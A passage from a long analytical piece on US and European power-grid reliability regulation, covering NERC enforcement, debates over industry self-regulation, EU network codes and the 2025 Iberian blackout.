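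Companies may still have acted on the earlier lessons, because each exercise exposed a different weakness. Executives met again in March 2024 to agree on the recommendations from GridEx VII, and Cancel told Daily Energy Insider that several companies had begun to carry them out. The organizers were also deliberately looking for weaknesses, since one objective of GridEx VIII was to find where backup communications needed strengthening.

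The result for the coordinating council is more worrying. Ball testified that the E-ISAC and its partners had already reviewed the council's emergency procedures because of earlier exercises, but GridEx VIII showed that the council's communication with reliability coordinators still needed work. A future exercise could repeat the communications failure with the same organizations to see whether they handle it better.

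### What a drill can test

A drill can reveal that a phone number is out of date, or that two control rooms cannot reach each other without the public network. It can also show whether the person on duty knows who has the authority to order customers disconnected. Such drills might have made FirstEnergy's operators more prepared to declare an emergency in 2003.

GridEx cannot show whether real equipment would survive an attack, because its organizers decide what fails. Drones did damage in GridEx VIII because the script called for it, though SkySafe, which sells drone detection, writes that the exercise showed drones can be used in attacks on infrastructure. The organizers also cannot script a failure that nobody has foreseen, like the clash of protection schemes that helped black out San Diego in 2011.

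Finding such problems takes detailed simulation and tests on equipment. The Department of Energy holds a separate annual exercise, Liberty Eclipse, on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes how the exercise trains power companies and officials to respond to cyberattacks. Testing what an attack does to a relay is much safer at a dedicated site than on a working grid.

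## Penalties and the case against self-regulation

Companies face no fine for performing badly in a GridEx drill, but they can be fined for breaking a NERC standard. Congress added the threat of fines in 2005 to a system that had relied on peer pressure. Large fines have been rare, and most violations now end without a fine. Critics of NERC object more broadly that the industry has too much control over what the rules require.

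### From a self-report to a fine

A typical case goes through six steps:

1. Someone finds a possible violation. Often the company finds it and sends a self-report to its regional entity. Otherwise it may come to light in an audit or an investigation after a disturbance. Reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators face an audit at least every three years.
2. The regional entity works out which requirement the company broke, for how many days, and whether the risk to the grid was minimal, moderate or serious.
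3. The company fixes the problem and takes steps to prevent a repeat, and the regional entity checks the work.
4. The company agrees to a settlement or contests the finding, first in a hearing and then in an appeal to NERC.
5. NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC, which sets out the facts, the penalty and the record of the case.
6. The company can ask for a review within 30 days, or FERC can start one itself. If neither does, the penalty takes effect.

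Companies almost never contest a finding. First and Faugust put the number of contested cases at about ten at most. From 2011 to 2020, NERC published 1,025 violations in its short-form notices of penalty, and all but 44 had settlements. FERC had re-examined the facts of a case from scratch only once, in 2015, when it upheld a $52,000 penalty. The findings may usually be sound, but a company may also settle when the case against it is weak, because lawyers would cost more than the fine.

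In a recent case, Orange and Rockland, a utility in New York and New Jersey, found that its ratings for 17 facilities did not follow its own method, partly because staff had overlooked some components. It reported itself and paid a $102,000 penalty, according to a summary by the compliance consultancy Certrec, *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000* (2025).

By law, a penalty must "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and reflect the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. Regional entities calculate it using one rating for how much harm a breach of the requirement could do and another for how far the company fell short. The maximum was $1,000,000 per violation per day until 2016, when FERC began adjusting it for inflation, according to the Federal Register's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustments* (2016). The eCFR's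 *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* lists it as $1,584,648 as of August 2026. A single violation lasting 100 days could therefore bring a fine of up to $158 million, so the legal maximum does not explain why most fines are small.

FERC can also investigate a company and fine it directly. It has used this power, usually together with NERC, after the most serious blackouts.

### A backlog of small violations

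At first, NERC and the regional entities processed minor violations almost as thoroughly as serious ones and audited companies against the same standards regardless of size. In 2008 FERC decided to examine settlements as closely as contested penalties and asked for more detail about each violation, including how many days it lasted. Even a minimal-risk violation with no fine required a settlement agreement, a second document that repeated its terms, the original report, a plan for fixing the problem, and proof that the company had carried it out.

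Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and the regional entities could not keep up. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024), a critique of NERC by three law professors, reports that some 3,000 of 5,500 possible violations were still open by 2010.

In October 2009 NERC tried to clear part of the backlog by filing 564 penalties against 140 companies at once, for violations it described as older and relatively minor. Of these penalties, 541 were for zero dollars. The other 23, against eight companies, came to $91,000, an average of just under $4,000. FERC accepted the filing and said the paperwork for a violation should be proportionate to its importance, and later suggested that NERC treat minor cases like parking or speeding tickets.

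NERC's first attempt at a ticket, in 2011, lasted only from January to August because the format suited too few cases. Its later methods survived:

| Method | Violations covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | The company fixes the problem and pays nothing |
| Find, fix, track and report | Minimal risk and some moderate risk | The company fixes the problem and pays nothing |
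| Notice of penalty | More serious or repeated violations | Usually a settlement, often with a fine |

A company can also keep its own log of minimal-risk violations instead of reporting each one separately, if its regional entity has first reviewed the company's internal controls. These violations normally become compliance exceptions.

FERC has accepted less paperwork but has insisted on seeing individual cases. In 2015 it rejected NERC's plan to keep compliance exceptions out of public view. In 2017 it rejected a similar plan for self-logged violations and refused to let NERC treat some moderate-risk cases as compliance exceptions. In 2021 NERC proposed to drop the minimum audit frequency for grid operators and to replace monthly reports on minimal-risk cases with periodic samples. FERC refused in 2022, saying the changes would remove much of NERC's enforcement from FERC's review.

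The faster methods did not clear the backlog quickly. The average age of an open violation fell only from 11.86 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013. Progress has since improved, and the backlog fell by nearly 50% during 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*.

Cybersecurity now dominates the caseload. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, while the most-violated operations and planning standard, which covers maintenance of protection systems, had 89. In the West, self-reports under the CIP standards rose by 50% in four years, with notable increases in problems with software patches and physical security, according to WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026).

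### The largest fines

On February 26, 2008, an engineer at a substation near Miami switched off two layers of protection while trying to diagnose a faulty switch. The relays could then no longer promptly clear a short circuit that followed, and customers using about 3,650 MW lost power across Florida. FERC and NERC investigated together. In October 2009, the same month that NERC filed its 564 small penalties, the utility Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million. The US Treasury and NERC each received $10 million, and the company had to spend the other $5 million on improving reliability.

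The 2011 blackout in the Southwest led to five settlements with FERC and NERC in 2014 and 2015, worth $37.9 million in total:

| Organization | Role in 2011 | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| WECC | Reliability coordinator | $16 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District | Owner of the transformers that disconnected early in the cascade | $12 million |
| CAISO | Operator of most of California's high-voltage grid | $6 million |
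| Arizona Public Service | Operator of the line that failed first | $3.25 million |
| Southern California Edison | Utility north of San Diego | $650,000 |

The largest settlement was with WECC, the body responsible for enforcing the standards in the West. FERC let the five organizations spend most of the money on improvements, including $13 million in WECC's case. This may do more for the grid than a payment to the Treasury, but it is a weaker punishment if the organization would have had to do the work anyway. WECC and CAISO are non-profit bodies and the Imperial Irrigation District is publicly owned, so they had no shareholders to bear the cost.

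The Western Area Power Administration, whose monitoring had failed before the blackout, is a federal agency. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that section 215 does not authorize fines against federal agencies, though they must still follow NERC's standards.

In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the CIP standards, its largest cybersecurity fine at the time. It rated 13 as serious and blamed a lack of engagement by managers, among other causes. NERC did not name the company, but E&E News reported, citing unnamed sources, that it was Duke Energy, one of the largest utilities in the country.

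The case intensified a dispute over whether to keep violators' names secret. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted FERC to name the company, and a private researcher, Michael Mabee, filed freedom-of-information requests for the names of other violators. They argued that customers, investors and state regulators should know which companies neglected security. Utilities replied that publishing a company's name along with a description of its weakness would help attackers choose a target.

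In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise under which NERC would publish the company's name, the standards it had broken and the amount of the fine, but keep the details confidential. After the industry objected, they decided in September 2020 to keep the entire filing confidential in cybersecurity cases.

The compromise was better than the policy that replaced it. Publishing a company's name and the size of its fine does little harm to its security, especially if NERC waits until the company has fixed its problems. CIP violations are now so common that the policy hides a large part of NERC's enforcement. FERC still sees the confidential filings, and its staff conduct some cybersecurity audits themselves. In fiscal year 2025, those audits found that most of the companies' processes met the standards but that some possible violations remained, according to Troutman Pepper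 Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). The audits are also confidential, so outsiders have to trust FERC's account of them.

### What the violation counts leave out

The number of recorded violations depends on how many violations companies commit and what share of them is found, so the true number can't be worked out from the count alone. Suppose the regional entities record 100 violations of a rule in a year. If companies and auditors find one violation in ten, the true number is 1,000, but if they find eight in ten, it is 125.

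NERC treats a high share of self-reports as a good sign, according to the energy services company NAES, because it suggests that companies are looking for their own mistakes. By that reasoning, the 50% rise in the West could be good news, but it could also mean security has worsened. WECC says self-reports depend on companies' internal controls, new versions of standards and problems that affect several related companies at once.

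A low number of fines is just as hard to interpret. Companies may be complying, the regional entities may be lenient, or auditors may be missing violations. Leniency and poor detection together weaken deterrence more than either does alone. If a company can save $1 million by skipping maintenance and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $5 million to make skipping it unprofitable on average. Few fines have been that large, although a violation also takes up staff time, requires repairs and reduces the regulator's trust in the company.

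A company is more likely to report its own violation if it expects a low fine or none. NERC's grace period for some new standards is based on the same reasoning, and WECC notes that the regional entities now have guidance on how to handle violations during it. But low fines may also lead companies to treat violations as paperwork.

FERC has noticed the gap in the evidence. In 2014 it wrote that find, fix, track and report had made NERC more efficient but that its direct benefit to reliability was "difficult to gauge". Ten years later it ordered NERC to develop better measures of its performance. NERC (2025) responded by proposing measures that include how promptly regional entities assess the risks of newly registered companies and how many violations they process compared with the number they receive. These would show whether a backlog was growing, but not whether enforcement had prevented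 any outages.

### The case against industry control

Macey, Welton and Wiseman accept that NERC has been reasonably successful at keeping the grid running, but argue that the conditions that once justified self-regulation have largely disappeared. Drawing on earlier research, they list three such conditions: the industry knows much more than the government does, its members have reason to police one another, and their interests match the public's.

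Nuclear power is their example of an industry that meets the second condition, because a disaster at one plant could ruin the owners of all the others. Electric utilities were in a similar position before the wholesale market opened to competition. The grid now also has independent generators, battery owners and companies that pay customers to use less power. Established utilities compete with many of these newcomers and help write the rules for them.

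Macey and colleagues argue that this makes NERC favor large gas, coal and nuclear plants and slows its adaptation to wind, solar and batteries. They criticize NERC for repeatedly warning about older plants retiring and recommending more secure fuel supplies for them, while paying less attention to storage, transmission and flexible demand. Others then use NERC's work for their own purposes. In 2017 the Department of Energy proposed guaranteed payments for plants such as coal and nuclear ones, and it mentioned NERC documents 161 times in its supporting material. FERC declined to adopt the proposal.

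They also describe how NERC's technical rules can affect who pays for what:

- Grid operators sometimes pay a plant to stay open because closing it would break a NERC standard. Concern about reliability also helped a large gas-fired plant near Boston get a guarantee of $400 million over two years.
- In 2014 NERC let Wisconsin Electric split its balancing authority in two. This allowed the company to recover the cost of keeping a coal plant open from other utilities in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. NERC had checked only whether the new balancing authority could do its job.
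- In the PJM area, a utility can build a line outside the regional planning process if it needs the line to meet NERC standards. About two-thirds of PJM's transmission investment has gone to local needs, although long regional lines would do more to connect wind and solar plants.

The paper concedes that it cannot prove utilities manipulate their planning criteria, and it does not accuse NERC of deliberately favoring coal in the Wisconsin case. These examples show that a neutral reliability rule can be worth a lot of money to the companies it covers. They are weaker evidence for taking rule-writing away from NERC, because a plant owner could exploit a standard written by FERC in the same way.

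The evidence that NERC's reports are biased is also mixed. After Winter Storm Uri, NERC and FERC mostly recommended better protection for power plants and their gas supplies. Macey and colleagues see this as a preference for the old system, but they agree that a secure gas supply is critical in the short run, and most of the units that failed burned gas. They also criticize the target of 15% spare capacity, because a cold snap can disable many of the spare plants at once. This is a good argument against relying on the target, but they note in a footnote that NERC uses 15% only for areas that have not supplied their own target, which a state or grid operator often sets.

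The case against self-regulation is more convincing about where NERC gets its information. Regional bodies supply the forecasts behind NERC's assessments and often draft the sections about their own areas. Two reviewers from elsewhere in the industry check each area's data, and a committee reviews the result, but the published report does not attribute individual conclusions, so an outsider can't easily tell a utility's forecast from NERC's own judgment.

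Utility executives also sit on the boards of the bodies that enforce the rules. ReliabilityFirst's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) lists executives from AEP, Exelon and FirstEnergy, the company at the center of the 2003 blackout, among its new directors. Another new director comes from Amazon, a major owner of data centers, so newer interests are gaining seats too. FERC requires enforcement staff to be independent of undue industry influence, but a board can still influence an organization's priorities without intervening in individual cases.

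### The defense from two FERC lawyers

First and Faugust, who were not writing on FERC's behalf, take a more favorable view. They say the system combines the industry's technical knowledge with strong federal oversight. In their account, FERC has let NERC become more flexible as it gained experience but has stepped in whenever NERC moved too slowly or tried to reduce FERC's oversight. They attribute much of the tension between FERC, NERC and the industry to section 215 itself, which gives all three a part in the same decisions.

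FERC's refusals in 2015, 2017 and 2022 support this account, because a captured regulator would probably have granted the industry's wish for less publicity. However, First and Faugust rely mainly on FERC's orders and NERC's filings, which are better evidence of what FERC demanded than of what happened afterward. Oversight has also failed at times. In 2021 FERC found that NERC had not completed its required audits of regional entities.

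The two papers disagree about how much power FERC has. Macey and colleagues write that the law makes FERC defer to NERC to an unusual degree, and they are right that FERC cannot write or amend a standard itself. But FERC has taken a narrow view of its duty to give NERC's expertise "due weight", and it has ordered changes to many of the standards it approved.

### Counting the votes

Macey and colleagues argue that the ballot on new standards gives established utilities too much influence. They list the voters in each segment as of 2023. Segments with at least ten voters count fully, and in smaller ones each voter counts for a tenth of a segment:

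| Segment | Voters | Weight if all of them vote |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 125 | 1.0 |
| Generators | 117 | 1.0 |
| Utilities that serve customers | 105 | 1.0 |
| Brokers, aggregators and marketers | 66 | 1.0 |
| Utilities that depend on others' transmission | 34 | 1.0 |
| Regional grid operators | 8 | 0.8 |
| Regional entities and similar bodies | 7 | 0.7 |
| Large customers | 5 | 0.5 |
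| Small customers | 3 | 0.3 |
| Governments | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 473 | 7.6 |

A utility that owns lines and power plants and serves customers can vote in three segments. Its total voting weight is 1/125 + 1/117 + 1/105, or about 0.026, while a company that only generates power has a weight of 1/117, or about 0.0085. This matches the paper's claim that utilities have at least three times the voting power of independent generators. The utility's advantage falls to about 1.7 times if both companies also trade electricity and vote in the fourth segment.

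The paper also says that the major utilities have "functional veto power". A draft fails if more than a third of the weighted vote, or about 2.53 of 7.6, opposes it. If all transmission owners and utilities that serve customers voted no, they would have 2.0, so they would still need just over half of the generators, many of which they own. Utilities can therefore block a draft if they are nearly unanimous, but they often disagree. For example, a city-owned utility and a large private company may want different rules.

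Large and small customers together have a voting weight of only 0.8, about a tenth of the total, although they pay for both the standards and the outages. They could not block a draft alone or offset much industry opposition. Each customer who votes has far more weight than a single transmission owner, so the problem is mainly that so few customers take part, since most have no reason to follow a technical ballot about relays.

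The ballots also do not always favor older plants. In 2024 they delayed the ride-through standard, which imposed costs on solar and wind plants. First and Faugust can point out that NERC's board can bypass a failed ballot, but it can do so only when FERC has issued a directive or circumstances are extraordinary. Otherwise the companies that must obey a rule have a good chance of stopping it.

### Delay under NERC and under FERC

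The critique repeatedly faults NERC for identifying new risks well but taking too long to act on them. In 2009 a NERC task force reported on how to accommodate large amounts of wind and solar power. By March 2010 FERC had grown impatient and gave NERC six months to submit a standard on how the grid should respond to changes in frequency. FERC issued several other orders critical of NERC on the same day, which people in the industry called the "March Massacre". The abandoned cold-weather project and the long wait for a ride-through standard fit the same pattern.

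NERC has moved faster since Macey and colleagues published their paper. It finished the ride-through standard and took about eight months to draft and file its first rules for data centers. FERC had ordered both. This supports First and Faugust's view that the federal backstop works, but also the critics' view that NERC needs outside pressure.

But FERC shares the blame for some of the delay. It could have ordered a ride-through standard soon after the first large loss of solar power in 2016 but waited until 2023. It took 41 months to write its own rule about gas pipelines after Winter Storm Elliott. If FERC drafted the standards, industry would no longer vote on them, but FERC would still have to decide that a problem was urgent. Macey and colleagues also acknowledge that FERC's rules could lead to lawsuits.

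### Two decades without another 2003

Defenders of the system can point out that no cascade as large as the one in 2003 has happened since Congress passed the law. But nobody can observe the same grid over the same years without mandatory standards. Blackouts on that scale are also rare enough that luck is a plausible explanation. The Northeast had two in the 40 years before the law, in 1965 and 2003, which is an average of 0.05 a year. If they happen at random and the law changed nothing, the chance of having none in the next 21 years is:

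$$P(0) = e^{-0.05 \times 21} \approx 0.35$$

So even useless standards would have had about a one-in-three chance of a clean record. The calculation is crude, because the grid has changed a great deal and two events are too few to establish a reliable average, but it shows that the absence of a disaster proves little. In 2021, Texas came within minutes of a complete blackout, which would have ended the clean record.

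The critics' outage figures are also a poor test of self-regulation. The critics write that the United States has more power outages than any other developed country and that major outages increased tenfold between the mid-1980s and 2012. But they also note that most outages start on local distribution lines, which NERC does not regulate. The period of the tenfold increase also includes about two decades before NERC's standards became mandatory.

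More specific measures, such as how often relays operate wrongly or how often the same plants fail at the same temperature, are more useful. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's 2026 *State of Reliability* found measurable improvements and said that the grid had performed reliably in 2025, although new risks were reducing the margin for error. NERC's chief executive told Congress that many operating measures were strong but demand was growing faster than supply (Robb (2026), in *Testimony of James B. Robb*). These results are consistent with the standards working, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the standards and how much from better equipment.

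### Proposals for reform

Macey and colleagues propose changes that range from new voting rules to a much more powerful FERC:

| Proposal | Who could adopt it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve about a third of the seats on NERC's board for public representatives | NERC, under pressure from FERC | Finding qualified people without close ties to the industry |
| Redraw the voting segments and rebalance the committee that oversees drafting | NERC, under pressure from FERC | Agreeing on which companies belong together |
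| Create an independent committee of federal and state officials to review NERC's work | FERC or Congress | More bureaucracy |
| Let FERC request specific amendments and give less weight to NERC's views | Congress | FERC would need more technical staff |
| Let FERC's staff draft the standards, with NERC as an adviser | Congress | Lawsuits, and Canada's reluctance to accept US federal rules |
| Make FERC responsible for most aspects of reliability, including where to build transmission lines | Congress | Opposition from states, and the cost of a larger FERC |

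FERC could press for the first two by threatening to withdraw NERC's certification. That threat would be hard to believe because no other organization is ready to take over. But FERC probably would not need it, since it has already made NERC change its rules several times.

The evidence best supports redrawing the segments because this addresses a measurable imbalance and leaves the engineers in place. Adding public trustees would help less with a draft that fails its ballot before reaching the board. Letting FERC amend the text would shorten some disputes but make FERC responsible for technical details that NERC's volunteers currently work out. Macey and colleagues recognize that FERC has trouble hiring engineers because the industry pays more, so they would keep NERC as an adviser even in their most ambitious plan.

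That plan, which they compare to the role of the Federal Reserve in banking, would address gaps that changing NERC's voting rules could not close. FERC could require regions to have enough generating capacity and could approve new transmission lines between them, powers that Congress left out of section 215. But the powers they list do not include requiring gas producers to protect their wells from freezing, so the plan as written would still leave regulation of Texas's wells to the state.

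## Europe's alternative: ENTSO-E and binding network codes

In the European Union, a public authority already decides the final text of the grid's rules, an arrangement that NERC's boldest critics want Congress to create in the United States. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts the rules as regulations that bind companies in every member state, and companies cannot vote them down. The industry still does most of the drafting through ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators (TSOs), which run the high-voltage grids.

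### How a network code becomes law

A network code is a binding EU regulation with technical rules for connecting to the grid or operating it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/943* (2019) sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission draws up a list of priorities every three years.
2. It asks ACER, the agency through which national energy regulators cooperate, for a framework guideline with the principles that the code should follow.
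3. It asks ENTSO-E for a draft, or the EU DSO entity, which represents local distribution companies, if the code mainly concerns them. A committee that includes ACER and some of the affected companies helps with the drafting.
4. ACER revises the draft and sends it to the Commission.
5. The Commission adopts the code. On some subjects a committee of member states votes on it first. On others, including connection and emergencies, the European Parliament or the national governments can block it before it takes effect.

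ACER's guideline is formally non-binding, but ACER can enforce it at the revision stage. According to Mondo Visione's *ACER publishes its framework guideline*, when ACER revised the draft cybersecurity code, it had to ensure that the draft followed the guideline and did not hamper market integration. If ENTSO-E fails to produce a draft, the Commission can ask ACER to write one.

FERC cannot rewrite a NERC standard, so it has to order a change and wait for NERC to make it. In the 2008 dispute over facility ratings, a regulator with ACER's powers could have put the disputed sentence back into the draft. European companies cannot outvote officials in a ballot, so they have to persuade them during consultations.

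The process has been slow despite these powers. ACER published its guideline on grid connection in July 2011, the Commission adopted the code for generators in April 2016, and most of its requirements applied only from April 2019. The cybersecurity code took 32 months from ACER's guideline to adoption in March 2024.

### Connection, operation and emergencies

The most important technical rules for reliability fall into three groups:

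| Subject | Adopted | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | 2016 | What generators, large customers and direct-current lines must be able to do, such as staying connected during a disturbance |
| System operation | 2017 | Operating limits, contingency studies, data exchange and reserves |
| Emergency and restoration | 2017 | Defense plans, including automatic load shedding, and plans for restarting a dead grid |

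The system operation rules are legally a "guideline", which here is as binding as a code but leaves more of the detail for TSOs to work out later. According to ENTSO-E's *Annex 1*, ACER approves the TSOs' methods that apply across Europe, and national regulators approve those for their own country. Regulators decide together on methods for a group of countries, and ACER decides if they cannot agree.

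Binding law also leaves room for national differences. The connection codes apply mainly to new equipment, so older plants may follow older national rules. An exception in the generator code lets Spain require plants to stay connected at up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid. The upper limit in most of the continent is 420 kilovolts.

### National enforcement and regional advice

National regulators enforce the codes against companies. ENTSO-E cannot fine anyone, and ACER has no staff who audit power plants the way NERC's regional entities do. The Commission can act against a government that neglects its own duties. RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a case against Spain on October 1, 2026, for failing to update its blackout response plan, which was due in January. Spain had two months to reply.

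Regional coordination centers do studies for several transmission system operators (TSOs) at once, such as checking a day ahead whether planned power flows are safe. On a few matters, a TSO must carry out the action a center specifies, unless that would violate operating limits. On other matters, the centers make recommendations, which a TSO can reject if it gives reasons. Each TSO runs its own grid in real time, and the centers, unlike a US reliability coordinator, have no authority over power plants in an emergency.

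The centers also help investigate major failures. *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, a notice from the center TSCNET, reports that the blackout in Spain and Portugal met the threshold for a separate inquiry by the centers, and that this inquiry became part of the main report.

### The voltage rise in Spain

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. It was Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by high voltage.

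Operators control voltage mostly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment on an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, while a lightly loaded line produces reactive power and raises the voltage.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the expert panel's findings. In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the grid twice swung back and forth for several minutes. The Spanish and French TSOs stopped the swings by cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. This was the agreed procedure, but it left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.

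Spain's wind and solar plants then made the rise worse because of how the rules told them to operate. They ran at a fixed power factor, which means that the reactive power *Q* they absorbed was always in the same proportion to the power *P* they produced:

$$Q = kP$$

If *k* is 0.2, a plant producing 100 MW absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If the plant cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10, even if the voltage is already too high. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. With the same *k*, that would have removed 100 units of absorption when the grid needed more.

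| Time | Event | Effect (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar plants cut their output or disconnect | 208 lost |
| From 12:32:00 | Net demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop panels disconnect | 317 added |
| 12:32:57 | High voltage disconnects a transformer near Granada, along with the plants behind it | 355 lost |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 lost |
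| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 lost |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal begin to slip out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | Relays open the alternating-current lines to France | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects | |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants. The grid lost more than 2,500 MW in 78 seconds, counting the extra demand.

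Spain let the voltage reach 435 kilovolts at times, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. That left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts, compared with 15 to 20 under the usual limit of 420. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed, because their protection was set too low or reacted without any delay.

Two other defenses were too weak. Several large conventional plants, which were supposed to adjust their reactive power to the grid's needs, reached the required level less than 75% of the time and faced no penalty for missing it. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish TSO, also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to the expert panel's press presentation, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026). Operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage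 dipped during the earlier swings, and they had to reconnect each one by hand.

Europe's scale for classifying incidents was also designed for slower events. According to an extract from the panel's report, posted on the blog gruizlegal (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the main cause of the blackout did not count as a violation.

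### Why load shedding failed

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries, and the panel found that it met the requirements. But it responds to low frequency, and by the time the frequency fell, high voltage had already disconnected too many plants. Shedding load also tends to raise the voltage further. Some of the disconnected circuits may have had solar panels, so the grid could have lost generation along with demand.

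Red Eléctrica (2025) reached a similar conclusion two months after the blackout, writing that the grid's defense systems could not isolate an incident of this kind. More inertia from spinning machines would not have prevented the blackout either. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe when the grid had more inertia.

Containment did work at the French border. The relays there opened the lines once the two sides were out of step, and the rest of Europe was unaffected apart from a brief disturbance in a small part of southwest France.

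Operators restarted the grid by importing power from France and Morocco and by building up islands around plants that can start without outside power. Several islands collapsed, and operators had to reconnect those areas from neighboring ones. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after the blackout.

Telephone systems failed at some distribution companies and power plants during the restoration. The emergency code already required the companies in each country's restoration plan to have voice communications that would work for 24 hours without outside power, so a new rule alone would not fix this. Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, later called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had fully tested the process, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*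 (González, 2026). Some of the plants in the restart plan were unavailable when operators needed them.

### The split of January 8, 2021

Four years earlier, the continental grid had survived a larger imbalance. At 14:04 on January 8, 2021, a coupler at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, a switch that joins two sections of the substation, was carrying too much current, and a relay opened it. The power moved to other lines and overloaded them, and the grid split in two within 43 seconds.

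The northwestern part was short of about 6,300 MW, and its frequency fell from the European norm of 50 Hz to 49.74 Hz. Large customers in France and Italy that had agreed to disconnect in an emergency did so automatically, cutting demand by about 1,700 MW, and generators raised their output. The southeastern part had a surplus of the same size, and its frequency jumped to 50.6 Hz until generators there cut back. Very few other customers lost power, and operators reconnected the two parts about an hour later.

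The 6,300 MW shortage in 2021 was more than twice the 2,500 MW loss in Spain, but Europe had prepared for that kind of shortage. The northwestern part was also so large that the shortage was a small share of its supply. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 MW of fast reserves for sudden losses, which would have covered the loss in Spain if the plants had failed for a reason other than high voltage.

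Prevention failed in both cases. In 2021 the operators had left the coupler out of their contingency studies, so they did not know that its loss could start a cascade.

### Three accounts of one blackout

The Spanish government, Red Eléctrica and the power companies each published an analysis of the blackout in June 2025. Giorgi (2025), in *Three perspectives on the blackout*, found that they agreed on the general picture but not on the root causes or the decisions made beforehand.

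According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the government's committee put much of the responsibility on Red Eléctrica for choosing the wrong mix of power plants for the day. Red Eléctrica disputed this and pointed to plants that had disconnected while the voltage was still within legal limits.

The large power companies also blamed Red Eléctrica. Their association, aelėc, commissioned a study from the consultancy Compass Lexecon and the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. An updated version concluded that the grid had only 60% of its usual margin for absorbing reactive power that day, according to Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025). But the original study, *Análisis de los acontecimientos que condujeron al cero eléctrico* (García, Riera and colleagues, 2025),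 relied partly on data from aelėc's members, which had an obvious interest in the result.

When the panel published its final report in March 2026, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it "did not fail". It argued that the N-1 criterion covers only a single failure and that at least nine incorrect disconnections had made this an N-9 event. It also cited simulations by panel members from outside the company, which showed no blackout when the conventional plants absorbed more reactive power.

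The simulations are good evidence against the power companies, but the N-9 argument is weak. High voltage was common to all nine disconnections, so they were not independent, and planners should have considered that plants with similar settings might disconnect together. The panel's list of causes also includes the manually operated reactors, which were Red Eléctrica's responsibility. The panel said it was not assigning liability, so its report does not clear Red Eléctrica either.

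A speaker for aelėc told a Congreso de los Diputados committee that disconnections of plants and customers had risen 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023, and that high voltage had disconnected equipment on April 22, six days before the blackout. These warnings make it harder for Red Eléctrica to call the blackout unforeseeable. They are also awkward for aelėc's members, who owned some of the plants.

The CNMC (2026) concluded that adequate rules and tools existed at the time. Renewable energy associations said in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that wind and solar plants had not been legally allowed to help control voltage. Their complaint fits the panel's finding about fixed power factors better than the CNMC's conclusion does. The CNMC was also judging its own work, because it approves Spain's operating procedures.

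### The inquiry and the fines

EU law requires an expert panel to investigate a blackout of this size. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists 49 panel members from TSOs, coordination centers, ACER and national regulators. Red Eléctrica and the CNMC had seats, but the panel's leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian TSOs that the blackout had not affected. The investigation took almost 11 months, compared with about eight for the US inquiries into the blackouts of 2003 and 2011.

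The panel could not explain some of the disconnections before the blackout because data was missing. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that the Portuguese and French TSOs delivered their data on time, but the owners of some plants in Spain said they had no fault records. The panel recommended a permanent data-sharing system so that future investigators would not have to negotiate for data.

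The CNMC decides on any penalties. On April 17, 2026, it began opening cases, including some against plants owned by Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). A week later the CNMC (2026) stressed that the cases did not in themselves attribute the blackout to these companies. Some of the cases concern conduct on days other than the day of the blackout.

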